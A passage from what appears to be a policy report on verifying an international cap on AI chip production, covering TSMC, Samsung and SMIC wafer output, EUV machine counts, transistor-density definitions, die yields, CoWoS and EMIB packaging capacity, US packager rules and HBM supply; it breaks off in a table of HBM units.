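Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85% to 95% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below. It gives a range because the usual estimate of 90% may include 7 nm capacity.

That range leaves other producers' output very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made about 3.4 million leading-edge wafers in 2025, so other producers could have made anywhere from 180,000 to 610,000. At the central yields for a B200, the other producers' wafers would supply the logic for 2.6 million to 8.8 million chips, compared with the 4.5 million that Nvidia sold that year. TSMC's rivals would probably get fewer good dies from each wafer, but an inspectorate that watched only TSMC could still miss enough silicon to match Nvidia's sales.

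TSMC now earns most of its wafer revenue from leading-edge processes. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm brought in 8% of wafer revenue, 3 nm 33% and 5 nm 28%, for a total of 69%. Another 10% came from 7 nm (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*).

Samsung is a distant second among contract manufacturers. Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) reports TrendForce's revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 72.5% for TSMC, 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC. These shares cover old and new processes together, so they only roughly indicate leading-edge output, and some of Samsung's new advanced orders are for HBM base dies rather than processors. Intel doesn't appear in the ranking. It can make leading-edge logic but uses its fabs mainly for its own processors.

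Amazon and Google are reportedly already considering Samsung as an alternative to TSMC because TSMC is short of 2 nm capacity, according to Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*. A cap on TSMC alone would create the same shortage and give Samsung and Intel the customers and money to catch up. The cap would have to cover all three companies from the start.

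SMIC is the hardest case. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) calls it China's only 7 nm-class contract manufacturer and reports that it used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8% from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. TSMC's revenue that quarter was almost fifteen times as large.

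SMIC's revenue is a poor guide to how many AI dies it makes. Its co-chief executive attributed a better-than-expected quarter to AI-related parts such as controllers and specialty memory, which are not AI chips in the sense used here. SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity is scarce, however. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe it as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them.

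### Counting lithography machines

An agreement could also count the machines needed to make leading-edge wafers. Every TSMC, Samsung and Intel process at 5 nm and below depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print very fine patterns. The Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines in commercial use. Each is roughly the size of a bus and needs regular service and spare parts from ASML, so it is fairly easy to list where they all are and keep the list current.

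The number of EUV machines in a fab limits how many wafers it can process. If a machine can expose 200 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, it can make about 1.4 million exposures a year. If a design needs 20 EUV exposures on each wafer, one machine can support about 70,000 wafers a year. Inspectors could compare this limit with the fab's declared output and ask for an explanation if the fab declared far fewer wafers than its machines could handle.

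The ceiling is loose because newer machines are faster and designs differ in how many EUV layers they need. Memory makers also use EUV machines for DRAM. A machine count is therefore better used to check a declared wafer count than to replace it.

It also misses SMIC altogether. American export controls, which the Netherlands and Japan have partly matched, keep EUV machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The wavelength of DUV light is too long to print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC relies on multipatterning, which splits a dense layer into several coarser patterns and prints them in turn. Epoch AI notes that this lowers throughput and raises costs and risk as the patterns get finer, and expects that SMIC won't get beyond a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

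Counting DUV machines instead would be much less informative, because fabs worldwide use them to make ordinary chips. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese fabs ran at full capacity on older processes in the first half of 2026. An inspector who found a hundred DUV machines in a Chinese fab would not know whether they were printing AI dies or chips for washing machines.

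The supply of tools is also harder to police than the EUV case suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes American controls on multipatterning techniques and on "node-agnostic" tools, which can be used to make both older and advanced chips. It also reports accusations that some of the Chinese firms the United States blacklisted in September 2025 had supplied SMIC with controlled equipment.

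### Process names and transistor density

A limit on "leading-edge" wafers needs a definition of leading edge, and the industry's process names don't provide one. These names once roughly described the size of a part of the transistor, but manufacturers now use them to mark generations, and no important part of a "3 nm" chip measures 3 nm. SMIC's names, such as N+2 and N+3, don't include a length.

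Transistor density is closer to a measurement than a process name is. Epoch AI gives 224 million transistors per square millimetre for N3P, the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, and 113 million for N+3, the densest process SMIC has in mass production. It expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to reach 137 million. The table compares a limit based on process names with two possible limits based on density.

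| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Covered by "5 nm and below"? | Covered by a limit of 100 million? | Covered by a limit of 120 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | No, if sold as 7 nm-class | Yes | No |
| SMIC N+4 | 137 | Open to dispute | Yes | Yes |

A limit based on process names would leave SMIC's status open to argument. Epoch AI calls SMIC's N+3 a 7 nm process in one place and a "5–7 nm equivalent" process in another. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports on a teardown that called N+3 "7nm-class" but found that SMIC had made its transistors denser. Under a name-based limit, SMIC could keep improving the process without crossing the limit, as long as it didn't change the name.

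A density limit avoids that problem, but only if the rule specifies how to measure density. Manufacturers' figures usually describe a standard mix of simple circuits packed as tightly as the process allows. Real chips also contain on-chip memory, wiring and other parts that take up more room. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 mm², or 98 million per square millimetre. A limit of 100 million per square millimetre, measured on finished dies, would therefore not cover the H100, even though TSMC makes it on a 5 nm-family process.

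Huawei's roadmap gives its 2025 Kirin phone processor a density of 155 million transistors per square millimeter, well above the 113 million that Epoch AI gives for SMIC's best process in production. The two figures presumably come from different methods, and a producer under a cap would choose whichever method gave the lower number. The Congressional Research Service mentions reports that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has already done something similar, recalculating the features of its chips so that they fell below American control limits set in 2022.

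Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on another and count the transistors in both against the area of one. This method, which it calls LogicFolding, raises the Kirin's stated density from 155 million in 2025 to 238 million in 2026 and, by Huawei's plan, 400 million in 2031. The 2026 increase comes from adding a partial second layer, so classifying the process under an agreement would require measuring each layer separately.

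The best definition is probably the density of a named reference circuit, measured in a single layer. Laboratories that take chips apart could check it on products anyone can buy. A density limit low enough to include SMIC would also include many non-AI wafers, including at least some from TSMC's 7 nm family. But the mask register would separate those from AI wafers, while a limit set too high would leave a whole producer outside the agreement.

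Wafers also differ in how many transistors they can hold. A 300 mm wafer has about 67,900 mm² of usable area. At the stated densities, that is room for 15 trillion transistors on an N3P wafer but fewer than 8 trillion on an N+3 wafer. Counting the two wafers as equal would therefore overstate SMIC's transistor output about twofold relative to N3P, even if every die worked.

### Why yield falls with die area

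Dies fail mainly because of tiny defects, such as a speck of dust or a broken wire. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, then a die of area A has an average of D × A defects. The probability that it has none is

yield = e^(−D × A)

Doubling a die's area squares its yield, because both halves must be free of fatal defects. A die that yields 50% would therefore yield 25% at twice the size.

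Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, the formula gives about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. The 70% is an assumption, not a figure SMIC has published.

The next table compares this "weak" producer with a "strong" one that has the central yield for B200 dies. That yield is 60% at 800 mm², which implies about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. Dies per wafer are round numbers.

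| Die area | Dies per wafer | Weak producer: yield | Weak producer: good dies | Strong producer: yield | Strong producer: good dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | 430 | 70% | 301 | 92% | 394 |
| 400 mm² | 135 | 35% | 48 | 77% | 105 |
| 665 mm² | 75 | 18% | 13 | 65% | 49 |
| 800 mm² | 60 | 12% | 7 | 60% | 36 |

The strong producer gets only about 1.3 times as many good dies from a wafer as the weak one for phone chips, but nearly five times as many for the largest AI dies. If each producer declared 10,000 wafers of 800 mm² dies, they would look equal in a wafer count, but the strong one would have 360,000 good dies and the weak one about 75,000. If the strong producer also had N3P's density and the weak one N+3's, the strong one's working dies would contain between nine and ten times as many transistors in total.

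The formula probably underestimates the yield of large dies. Defects tend to cluster, so several can fall on one die while its neighbours have none. Common formulas that allow for clustering would put the yield of the 800 mm² die at around 20% instead of 12%. The weak producer would still get only about a third as many good dies as the strong one.

Under a wafer cap, a producer can still make more good dies by raising its yields, and a producer with low yields has the most to gain. If its yield on 800 mm² dies rose from 12% to 60%, its output would grow almost fivefold, so its government might readily accept a wafer quota equal to its rivals'. A cap on good dies would prevent that growth. It would also weaken the producer's incentive to raise yields, since doing so would save money but wouldn't allow it to make more chips.

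### Getting more from the same count

A company under a wafer cap can raise its output by dividing a large die into smaller ones, known as chiplets, and joining them in the package. If an 800 mm² design were split into two 400 mm² dies, then by the table's figures the strong producer would go from 36 large dies per wafer to 52 working pairs, a gain of about 45%. The weak producer would go from 7 to 24, more than three times as many. The real gains would be smaller because connections between the two halves use some area and power.

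Huawei has already moved to smaller dies. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 910C had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the 950, has two of about 400 mm² each. The likely reason is yield, since many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC and the 950 depends much more on SMIC. At the weak producer's defect rate, a wafer would supply enough dies for 24 of the new chips but only about 7 of the old ones. Even though the new dies are smaller, that is more than twice as much working silicon per wafer.

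A cap on dies would instead encourage designers to make each die as large as the machines allow, because two chiplets would use up twice as much of the quota as one large die. If the rule counted only dies above a certain size, to leave out phone processors, designers could easily escape it by splitting a large die into smaller ones. Counting the total area of good dies would remove both incentives, because two dies of 400 mm² would count the same as one of 800 mm².

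Partly defective dies are another difficulty. An AI die consists largely of identical processing blocks, and designers include more than they intend to sell. The H100's die has 144, but the main version uses 132, so Nvidia can switch off up to 12 that don't work. A die with more faults might still be usable in a cheaper product.

The producer can therefore choose which dies to call "good". In the weak producer's case, an 800 mm² die has about two defects on average. If every defect fell in a block that the producer could switch off, accepting dies with up to two defects would raise the yield from 12% to 65%. Some defects fall in parts that a chip can't do without, so the gain would be smaller in practice. Still, a producer could report most of a wafer's dies as failed because they don't meet the standard for its best product, then quietly package the usable ones as a different product. The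 rule should count every usable die that leaves the test floor, whatever product it will be sold as.

Counting salvaged dies in full also has a drawback, because some of them are slow. The Congressional Research Service explains that Nvidia's H20, designed to stay within American export limits, is a modified H100 with fewer cores. It has about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed. In a die count, 650,000 H20s would count as 650,000 H100-equivalents instead of fewer than 100,000. An agreement could give slower versions a lower weight, but only if the producer had permanently disabled the unused cores.

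A company can also get round a cap that covers only the newest processes by using older ones. At half the transistor density, it needs about twice as much silicon for the same circuits. The Congressional Research Service warns that advanced packaging may let companies get round export controls by grouping several chips from older processes. Huawei's plans depend heavily on this approach. It wants the Ascend 970 in 2028 to be four times as fast as the 950, but Epoch AI expects the new process to increase density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more of them.

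Extra silicon uses more electricity, and larger packages fail more often. These drawbacks would discourage a company that could buy 3 nm wafers, but they matter much less to one that has no other choice. A wafer count would show the substitution only if it covered the older process.

Wafer-scale chips are an extreme case in the opposite direction. Cerebras, an American company, makes a single processor of 46,225 mm² from almost an entire TSMC wafer. A die count would record it as one die, although it has as much silicon as 58 dies of 800 mm². At the strong producer's defect rate it would contain about 30 defects, so it has spare cores and wiring to route around them. It keeps its working memory on the same silicon instead of using HBM, so a count of memory stacks would miss it. Wafer-scale chips are a small part of the market, but a cap that counted each as one die would give designers a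 strong reason to make more of them. Counting wafers or silicon area would avoid this.

The word "chip" or "GPU" can mean either a die or a package, even when no one is trying to evade a rule. Nvidia announced a Rubin server system in 2025 as the NVL144, counting its 144 dies. In 2026 it renamed the system NVL72, counting the 72 packages that hold them, as Epoch AI notes. A treaty that allowed a million "GPUs" would permit a million Rubin packages under the new name but only half a million under the old one. In 8-bit arithmetic, those totals equal 8.8 million and 4.4 million H100-equivalents. The treaty would have to define the unit itself, since manufacturers can change their product names.

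### Hiding a fab and hiding dies

A leading-edge fab is one of the hardest factories to hide. It needs a very large clean building, a lot of electricity and water, and steady deliveries. Its machines come from a small number of foreign suppliers, whose engineers service them and would know where they are. China is trying to replace these suppliers, but Epoch AI thinks Chinese advanced lithography machines are unlikely to arrive before 2030.

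Hiding what a known fab makes would be easier than hiding a new fab. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts say Huawei built its Ascend chips at Chinese fabs that American officials knew about but had not put on the export blacklist. It also reports that American officials have had difficulty inspecting licensed buyers in China. An agreement would therefore need a list of fabs, regardless of owner, and a right to enter each one.

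A declared fab could process undeclared wafers alongside legitimate ones. A fab running at 90% of capacity could add a few, and a full one could make AI dies in place of phone processors. In the second case, the total number of wafers would look normal, and only the mask and test records would show the change. This is the main reason to inspect those records even if the cap applies to wafers.

Dies are much easier to hide. One carrier of 25 wafers holds about 1,500 dies of 800 mm², of which 900 would work at a 60% yield. Those would make about 360 finished B200s, or 817 H100-equivalents. The 25 wafers weigh little more than 3 kg. Once cut from the wafers, the 900 good dies take up just over half a litre, without their protective trays.

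The wafers holding the logic dies for a million B200s would fill about 2,800 carriers. Once cut, the loose dies would fit in 1.6 cubic metres, about the volume of a large wardrobe, and a company could store them for years, as Huawei has done with dies from TSMC. An inspector therefore has to count the dies at the test floor, before they leave. If some leave uncounted, the next chance to find them is at a packaging line, since a bare die can't run anything until someone connects it to power and memory.

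## Counting at advanced packaging

Advanced packaging joins an AI chip's logic and memory into a single unit. It is the first step at which an inspector can count finished units rather than parts, some of which may never end up in an AI chip.

The packager has to know exactly which parts it is joining, so its work order for a B200 lists two logic dies and eight memory stacks of a named type. The testing company then runs the finished package under power and sorts it by speed and number of working processing blocks. An inspector at the test floor could therefore count the chips and record each one's computing power without assuming anything about yield. The inspector would also see that a cut-down version such as the H20 is slower.

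Each package can also carry a serial number. Manufacturers already print codes on package lids and can burn an identifier into the silicon. If the inspectorate kept a register of these numbers, it could check any chip found in a data centre years later, and a chip with no entry would be evidence of an undeclared line.

The main drawback is that the count comes late. A producer that exceeds its limit has already built the extra chips by then, so inspectors can only have them stored or destroyed.

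Several companies may also handle the same package. After TSMC joins the dies and memory to the interposer, each cut piece must then be mounted on a substrate, the small board that connects the chip to the server. TSMC outsources some of that work to firms such as SPIL and Amkor, and KYEC does the final test. If each company declared its output, the same chip could be counted three times. The official count should therefore come from the final test, and the other plants' records should be used to check it.

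A producer could still hide good packages by reporting them as scrap. This would be easier to notice than at the fab if packaging yields are as high as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. At that yield, TSMC loses one package in fifty, so a packager that claimed to lose a fifth of its output would need to explain the difference.

The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's central estimate of 80% for the B200. The higher figure may cover only TSMC's own steps, or average over older products that are easier to package. If it applied to the B200, each packaging wafer would yield 15.7 finished chips instead of 12.8, or 23% more.

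### Packages and packaging wafers

Published CoWoS figures are in packaging wafers, and an agreement could use the same unit. But fewer packages fit on a wafer as they get larger, and their size is growing quickly. Package size is usually measured against the reticle limit, the largest area that a single exposure can cover, about 850 mm². Epoch AI reports that TSMC's largest CoWoS packages will go from 5.5 times this limit in 2026 to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

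The table shows how this affects the count. The third column divides the wafer's usable area by the interposer's area. The fourth column estimates how many whole rectangles of that size fit on a round wafer, which is lower because large rectangles leave a lot of unused space at the edge.

| Package size | Interposer area | Packages per wafer, by area alone | Whole packages that fit | Silicon per wafer, in reticle areas |
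|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 reticles (2026) | 4,700 mm² | 14.5 | about 10 | 55 |
| 9.5 reticles (2027) | 8,100 mm² | 8.4 | about 5 | 48 |
| 14 reticles (2028) | 11,900 mm² | 5.7 | about 4 | 56 |

A wafer that holds ten of the 2026 packages would hold only four of the 2028 ones, but the total area for logic and memory would hardly change. A cap on packages would therefore let designers put about two and a half times as much silicon in each one. A cap on packaging wafers would prevent most of that growth but, like every other count of parts, would not capture the gains from denser transistors.

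The simplest solution is to count packages and weight each one by its rated computing power. A package that does more arithmetic would then use up more of the quota, whatever its size. Counting packaging wafers would still be a useful check, since a plant that processed 1,000 wafers with ten packages on each should be able to account for 10,000 packages, including those that failed.

Larger packages also cost more when they fail. Epoch AI points out that each one holds more logic and memory, and that every extra part adds another chance of an assembly fault. These risks may slow the move to very large packages, but TSMC and Nvidia evidently expect the move to be worthwhile.

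A rule that gives package size in reticles has to specify which area it means, because Intel and TSMC measure different ones. According to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026), the "nine-reticle" figure for the package Intel is starting to make is the combined area of the compute and memory silicon, whereas TSMC's 9.5 is the area of the interposer underneath, including any gaps between the dies. Specifying the area of a named component in square millimetres would be safer.

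### TSMC's CoWoS capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures in the table below are analysts' estimates or leaks from suppliers. The range for the end of 2025 is the one Epoch AI uses. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a Taiwanese news report, gives about 130,000 for the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 for 2027.

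| Date | Estimated CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| End of 2026 | about 130,000 |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, TSMC could have processed about 1.2 million wafers that year, nearly twice the 2025 total of 645,000. A cap set at 2025 output would have required TSMC to leave almost half of its 2026 capacity idle.

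The estimates are too rough to serve as a baseline, so negotiators would need TSMC's own records. TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the investment bank Mizuho raised its forecast for 2026 from 120,000 wafers a month to 140,000. The new forecast is 10,000 wafers a month above AsiaAI.FYI's figure of 130,000, enough to package about 1.5 million more B200s over a year at the central yields.

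Supply is short even at this rate of growth. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" at the company's July results conference, according to Wang (2026) (*TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October, Tom's Hardware relayed a report, which TSMC had not confirmed, that the company might raise its packaging prices by up to 20% (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

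According to Chen, packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive. Inspectors who could see the orders would learn about an expansion well before it produced any extra packages. But packaging capacity can still grow much faster than fab capacity, which takes years to build, so a limit on packaging machines would need frequent checks.

### Server processors on the same lines

TSMC also uses CoWoS for chips that are not AI accelerators. Mizuho attributed its higher forecast to demand for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside AI chips. Morgan Stanley expects the same demand to increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). AMD also sells AI chips, but Morgan Stanley attributes the change to processors that support AI agents.

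This weakens a cap on packaging capacity. If server CPUs and other products pushed the four big American designers' share of CoWoS down from 87% to 70%, those designers could increase their use by up to 43% under a frozen total, instead of 15%. The trend also makes the total harder to interpret, because a rise of 50,000 wafers a month could mean many more AI chips or many more server CPUs.

Counting packages by product avoids this problem, because the packager knows whether a package contains an AI chip or a server CPU. Inspectors could open a few packages to check.

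### Intel and the outside packagers

TSMC has less control over advanced packaging than over leading-edge logic, and customers who can't get CoWoS capacity are looking elsewhere. Most seem to be looking at Intel's alternative, EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge).

Intel's EMIB uses small silicon bridges instead of an interposer. The bridges sit in the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies, so the dense wiring is only where two dies meet. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to bring power up to the chips. *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026) gives 12 bridges for a package 80 mm across and 20 for one of 120 mm.

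TSMC's CoWoS package uses a large piece of an interposer wafer, while Intel's EMIB package uses only a few small pieces of silicon and gets most of its area from a substrate panel. If an agreement counted packaging wafers, a designer could reduce its count to almost zero by moving from TSMC to Intel, without making fewer chips.

Google may be about to do this on a large scale. *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google has chosen EMIB-T over TSMC's CoWoS-L for its next TPU, codenamed Humufish. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) puts the order at more than 3 million chips in 2028. Packaging that many chips with CoWoS would take about 200,000 wafers at 15 packages per wafer, roughly the figure for the B200, but a count of packaging wafers would include none of these chips.

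Microsoft is moving in the same direction. On November 18, 2026, Intel (2026) announced an agreement that covers advanced packaging for Microsoft's cloud business. 金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026) notes that Microsoft's earlier AI chips, the Maia 100 and 200, used CoWoS. It also notes that the companies gave no volumes for the new deal. The announcement doesn't name the chip either, so Microsoft could start with something other than an AI accelerator.

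Intel still has to show that it can make very large packages in quantity. At a briefing on December 4, 2026, it told reporters that it had begun the first production batches of a 120 mm EMIB-T package and validated HBM from all three major suppliers for packages of this class, and that volumes would rise in 2027. GeekRadar reports that Intel didn't say what share of packages work at this size. A substrate that wide can bend as it heats and cools, which pulls the tiny contacts out of line. Fewer large packages also fit on each panel. A 120 mm package covers 2.25 times the area of an 80 mm one, so counting panels would raise the same difficulty as counting wafers.

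Cost gives designers another reason to switch. Analysts at Bernstein estimate that packaging a chip like Nvidia's Rubin costs a few hundred dollars with EMIB and $900 to $1,000 with CoWoS (Wedelek, 2026, *Coraz więcej klientów interesuje się technologią EMIB*). Wedelek adds that Nvidia is exploring Intel's packaging for its Feynman generation. Large CoWoS packages use only about 60% of the silicon, compared with about 90% for EMIB. The savings are small next to the price of a finished AI chip, so the shortage at TSMC is probably the stronger motive.

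Other companies are adding capacity too. SPIL, one of the firms that package Blackwell, belongs to ASE, the largest outside assembly company. AsiaAI.FYI reports that orders TSMC can't fill are going to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. Amkor also has an agreement to expand EMIB production, according to *Intel and Amkor Team Up to Scale EMIB Packaging Production* (2025).

An agreement that began with TSMC and its partners in 2025 would have to add Intel's lines by 2027, including those in Malaysia. Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion over two years on equipment and automation at its packaging complex in Penang. Malaysia might not be an obvious party to a chip treaty because it has no leading-edge fab, but inspectors would need access to the Penang complex.

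### AI chips in ordinary packages

Some AI chips avoid advanced packaging, usually by not using HBM. Conventional memory sends its data over far fewer wires, so it can sit outside the processor's package and connect through an ordinary circuit board. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell uses a graphics memory called GDDR7 in this way.

The RTX Pro 6000's main disadvantage is slower memory. Epoch AI lists its bandwidth as 1.6 terabytes a second, a fifth of the B300's 8. It also does 4-bit calculations at about 15% of the B300's speed, partly because it has one logic die instead of two.

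The slower memory matters little when a language model reads a prompt but a lot when it writes the answer. The model reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill that mostly needs arithmetic. It then writes the answer one piece at a time, which is called decoding, and has to fetch the model's data from memory again for each piece. Epoch AI thinks American AI companies may already be using the RTX Pro 6000 for prefill and keeping chips with HBM for decoding.

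Huawei designed its Ascend 950PR for prefill too. The chip matches the RTX Pro 6000 in 4-bit speed and bandwidth, and a purported photograph shows its memory too far from the logic to be HBM. But its two compute dies need a fast connection, so it may require some advanced packaging even without HBM. A rule that defined AI chips by their use of HBM would exclude the 950PR, but one that covered every dense connection between logic dies might include it.

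A rule could also count every chip above a certain computing power at its final test, whatever its package. That would catch the RTX Pro 6000, but it would mean inspecting more plants, since many more companies can do conventional packaging. It would also cover some graphics cards that people buy for games or design work. An agreement could begin with chips in advanced packages and add conventionally packaged ones if sales of those to data centres grew.

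### Hiding a packaging line

A secret packaging line would be easier to build than a secret fab. The finest wiring on an interposer is tens of times coarser than the finest on a leading-edge die, so a packaging plant doesn't need EUV machines. It still needs clean rooms and expensive equipment, but Intel's $2.7 billion packaging programme in Penang is small compared with a leading-edge fab, which can cost more than $20 billion.

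To package a million B200s a year, the line would need to process only about 6,500 packaging wafers a month at the central yields, or 5% of TSMC's estimated capacity at the end of 2026. A company that already packages phone chips could put such a line inside an existing plant, where its deliveries and power use would attract little attention.

China is the most likely place for an undeclared line to succeed. Epoch AI counts packaging among China's strengths, because foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. These firms have staff, buildings and experience with large-scale production. They may not yet be able to make the largest packages at good yields, but a country trying to evade a cap could accept more scrap than a commercial firm would.

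Export controls also restrict packaging tools less than lithography tools. Epoch AI examined the tools for eight steps of hybrid bonding, a method of stacking dies by joining their copper contacts directly, without solder. Five steps use tools that the controls don't cover: cutting the dies apart, fixing thinned wafers to temporary carriers, bonding whole wafers, bonding single dies to a wafer, and inspecting the result. The controls cover the machines that fill vertical connections with copper. They also cover the machines that etch the holes for these connections when the supplier is Lam Research, an American company, but not when it is Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one. Restrictions on grinding machines are limited.

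Hybrid bonding is more demanding than CoWoS, which joins parts with solder bumps. But interposers also need vertical connections, thinning and cutting, so many of the same tools are useful for both.

Chinese firms seem to be buying bonding machines. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond single dies, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, since Besi's customers also make products other than AI chips. Chinese suppliers are also catching up, and Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. Inspectors could ask Besi and its competitors for customer lists, but the resulting list of bonding machines would be far less complete than a list of EUV machines.

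A hidden packaging line still needs logic dies and usually HBM. If inspectors have good counts at the fab and the memory plant, the line can only use parts diverted from the counted supply or stored before the agreement. The biggest risk is therefore a country with its own undeclared supply of dies and HBM.

### The American rule on packagers

The United States has already placed reporting duties on packagers. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule after TSMC dies had reached Huawei through another company. The rule relies on packagers' statements because a packager knows how many dies go into each package and whether the package includes HBM, while the fab that made the dies may not.

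CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the rule covers exports of all logic chips made on processes of 16 or 14 nm and below, including chips unrelated to AI. To export one without a licence, the fab needs a chip designer or packager accepted by the Commerce Department to attest to the chip's performance. A fab that packages the chip itself can provide the attestation.

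The test is partly a transistor count. The earlier threshold was 50 billion transistors in a chip with HBM. The 2025 rule lowered it to between 30 and 40 billion, depending on whether the package contains HBM and when the export takes place. An H100, with 80 billion, is far above both thresholds. But at the density Epoch AI gives for TSMC's N3P process, 30 billion transistors fit on 134 mm², about the size of a phone processor. Officials can therefore use the threshold to select chips to examine, but a cap would still require knowing each chip's computing power.

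The department keeps lists of approved designers and packagers. According to CSIS, no Chinese packager has approval, and Chinese designers can't get it. CSIS also cites reports that TSMC stopped shipping orders for packaging in China, even when an approved company owned the plant. A packager that loses its approval could lose all its work on these processes, so packagers have a strong reason to report honestly.

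The rule also calls for fabs to vet their customers and report on them to the department. Designers could use a temporary "authorised" status until April 13, 2026, after which the rule required them to apply for full approval. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate set of chip export limits issued the same week as the foundry rule, but it left the foundry rule in place. The CSIS account predates the April 2026 deadline, and it is unclear whether the department has since changed the requirements.

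An agreement could borrow the attestations and the approved list, but the rule doesn't limit how many chips anyone makes. It also relies heavily on what companies report, and CSIS doubts that the department has the capacity to check those reports. The rule excludes Chinese packagers, so it doesn't show American officials what JCET or Tongfu produces for Huawei. A cap that included China would require adding those companies to the list and sending inspectors to their plants.

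## Counting high-bandwidth memory

Three companies supply almost all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and nearly all of it goes into AI chips. Inspectors at a memory plant therefore wouldn't have to separate AI chips from phone processors, as they would at a logic fab. HBM also accounts for about half of an AI chip's production cost, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). The main weakness of counting HBM is that designers can build AI chips with less of it, or none.

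### Suppliers and supply in late 2026

SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make 97% of HBM wafers, according to Grunewald and Akula. The market research firm Counterpoint gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15% (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*). Samsung may since have taken the lead, as Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM revenue of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*).

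A cap on the total would work the same way whichever company leads, but quotas for each company would depend on the base year negotiators picked. Shares from mid-2025 would give SK Hynix more than four times Samsung's quota, while Bernstein's latest estimates would give Samsung the larger quota.

Bernstein worked out its figures from South Korea's export statistics. Samsung packages its HBM in one province and SK Hynix makes its HBM in two others, so regional exports roughly separate the companies. The statistics also show destinations. Malaysia received 22% of September's HBM exports. An inspectorate could use the same records to check a producer's declaration, at least for exported memory.

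Revenue is a poor guide to how much memory the companies made. Counterpoint found that total DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly five times its level a year earlier, while shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4%, so most of the rise came from prices (凤凰网, *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%*, 2026). TrendForce expects contract prices for all DRAM, including HBM, to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026).

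The shortage will probably last. Counterpoint doesn't expect the main new memory fabs to start production until 2028. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM shipments, measured in bits, will grow by 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand.

### Stacks, gigabytes, bandwidth or wafers

An inspector could count HBM in at least four units. The table compares these units for the memory in a million working chips of each of three Nvidia models. All three models have eight stacks per chip. The B200 uses 8-layer stacks of HBM3E, the B300 uses 12-layer stacks of HBM3E, and Rubin uses 12-layer stacks of HBM4, the next generation.

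| Unit | One million B200s | One million B300s | One million Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 8 million | 8 million | 8 million |
| Gigabytes | 192 million | 288 million | 288 million |
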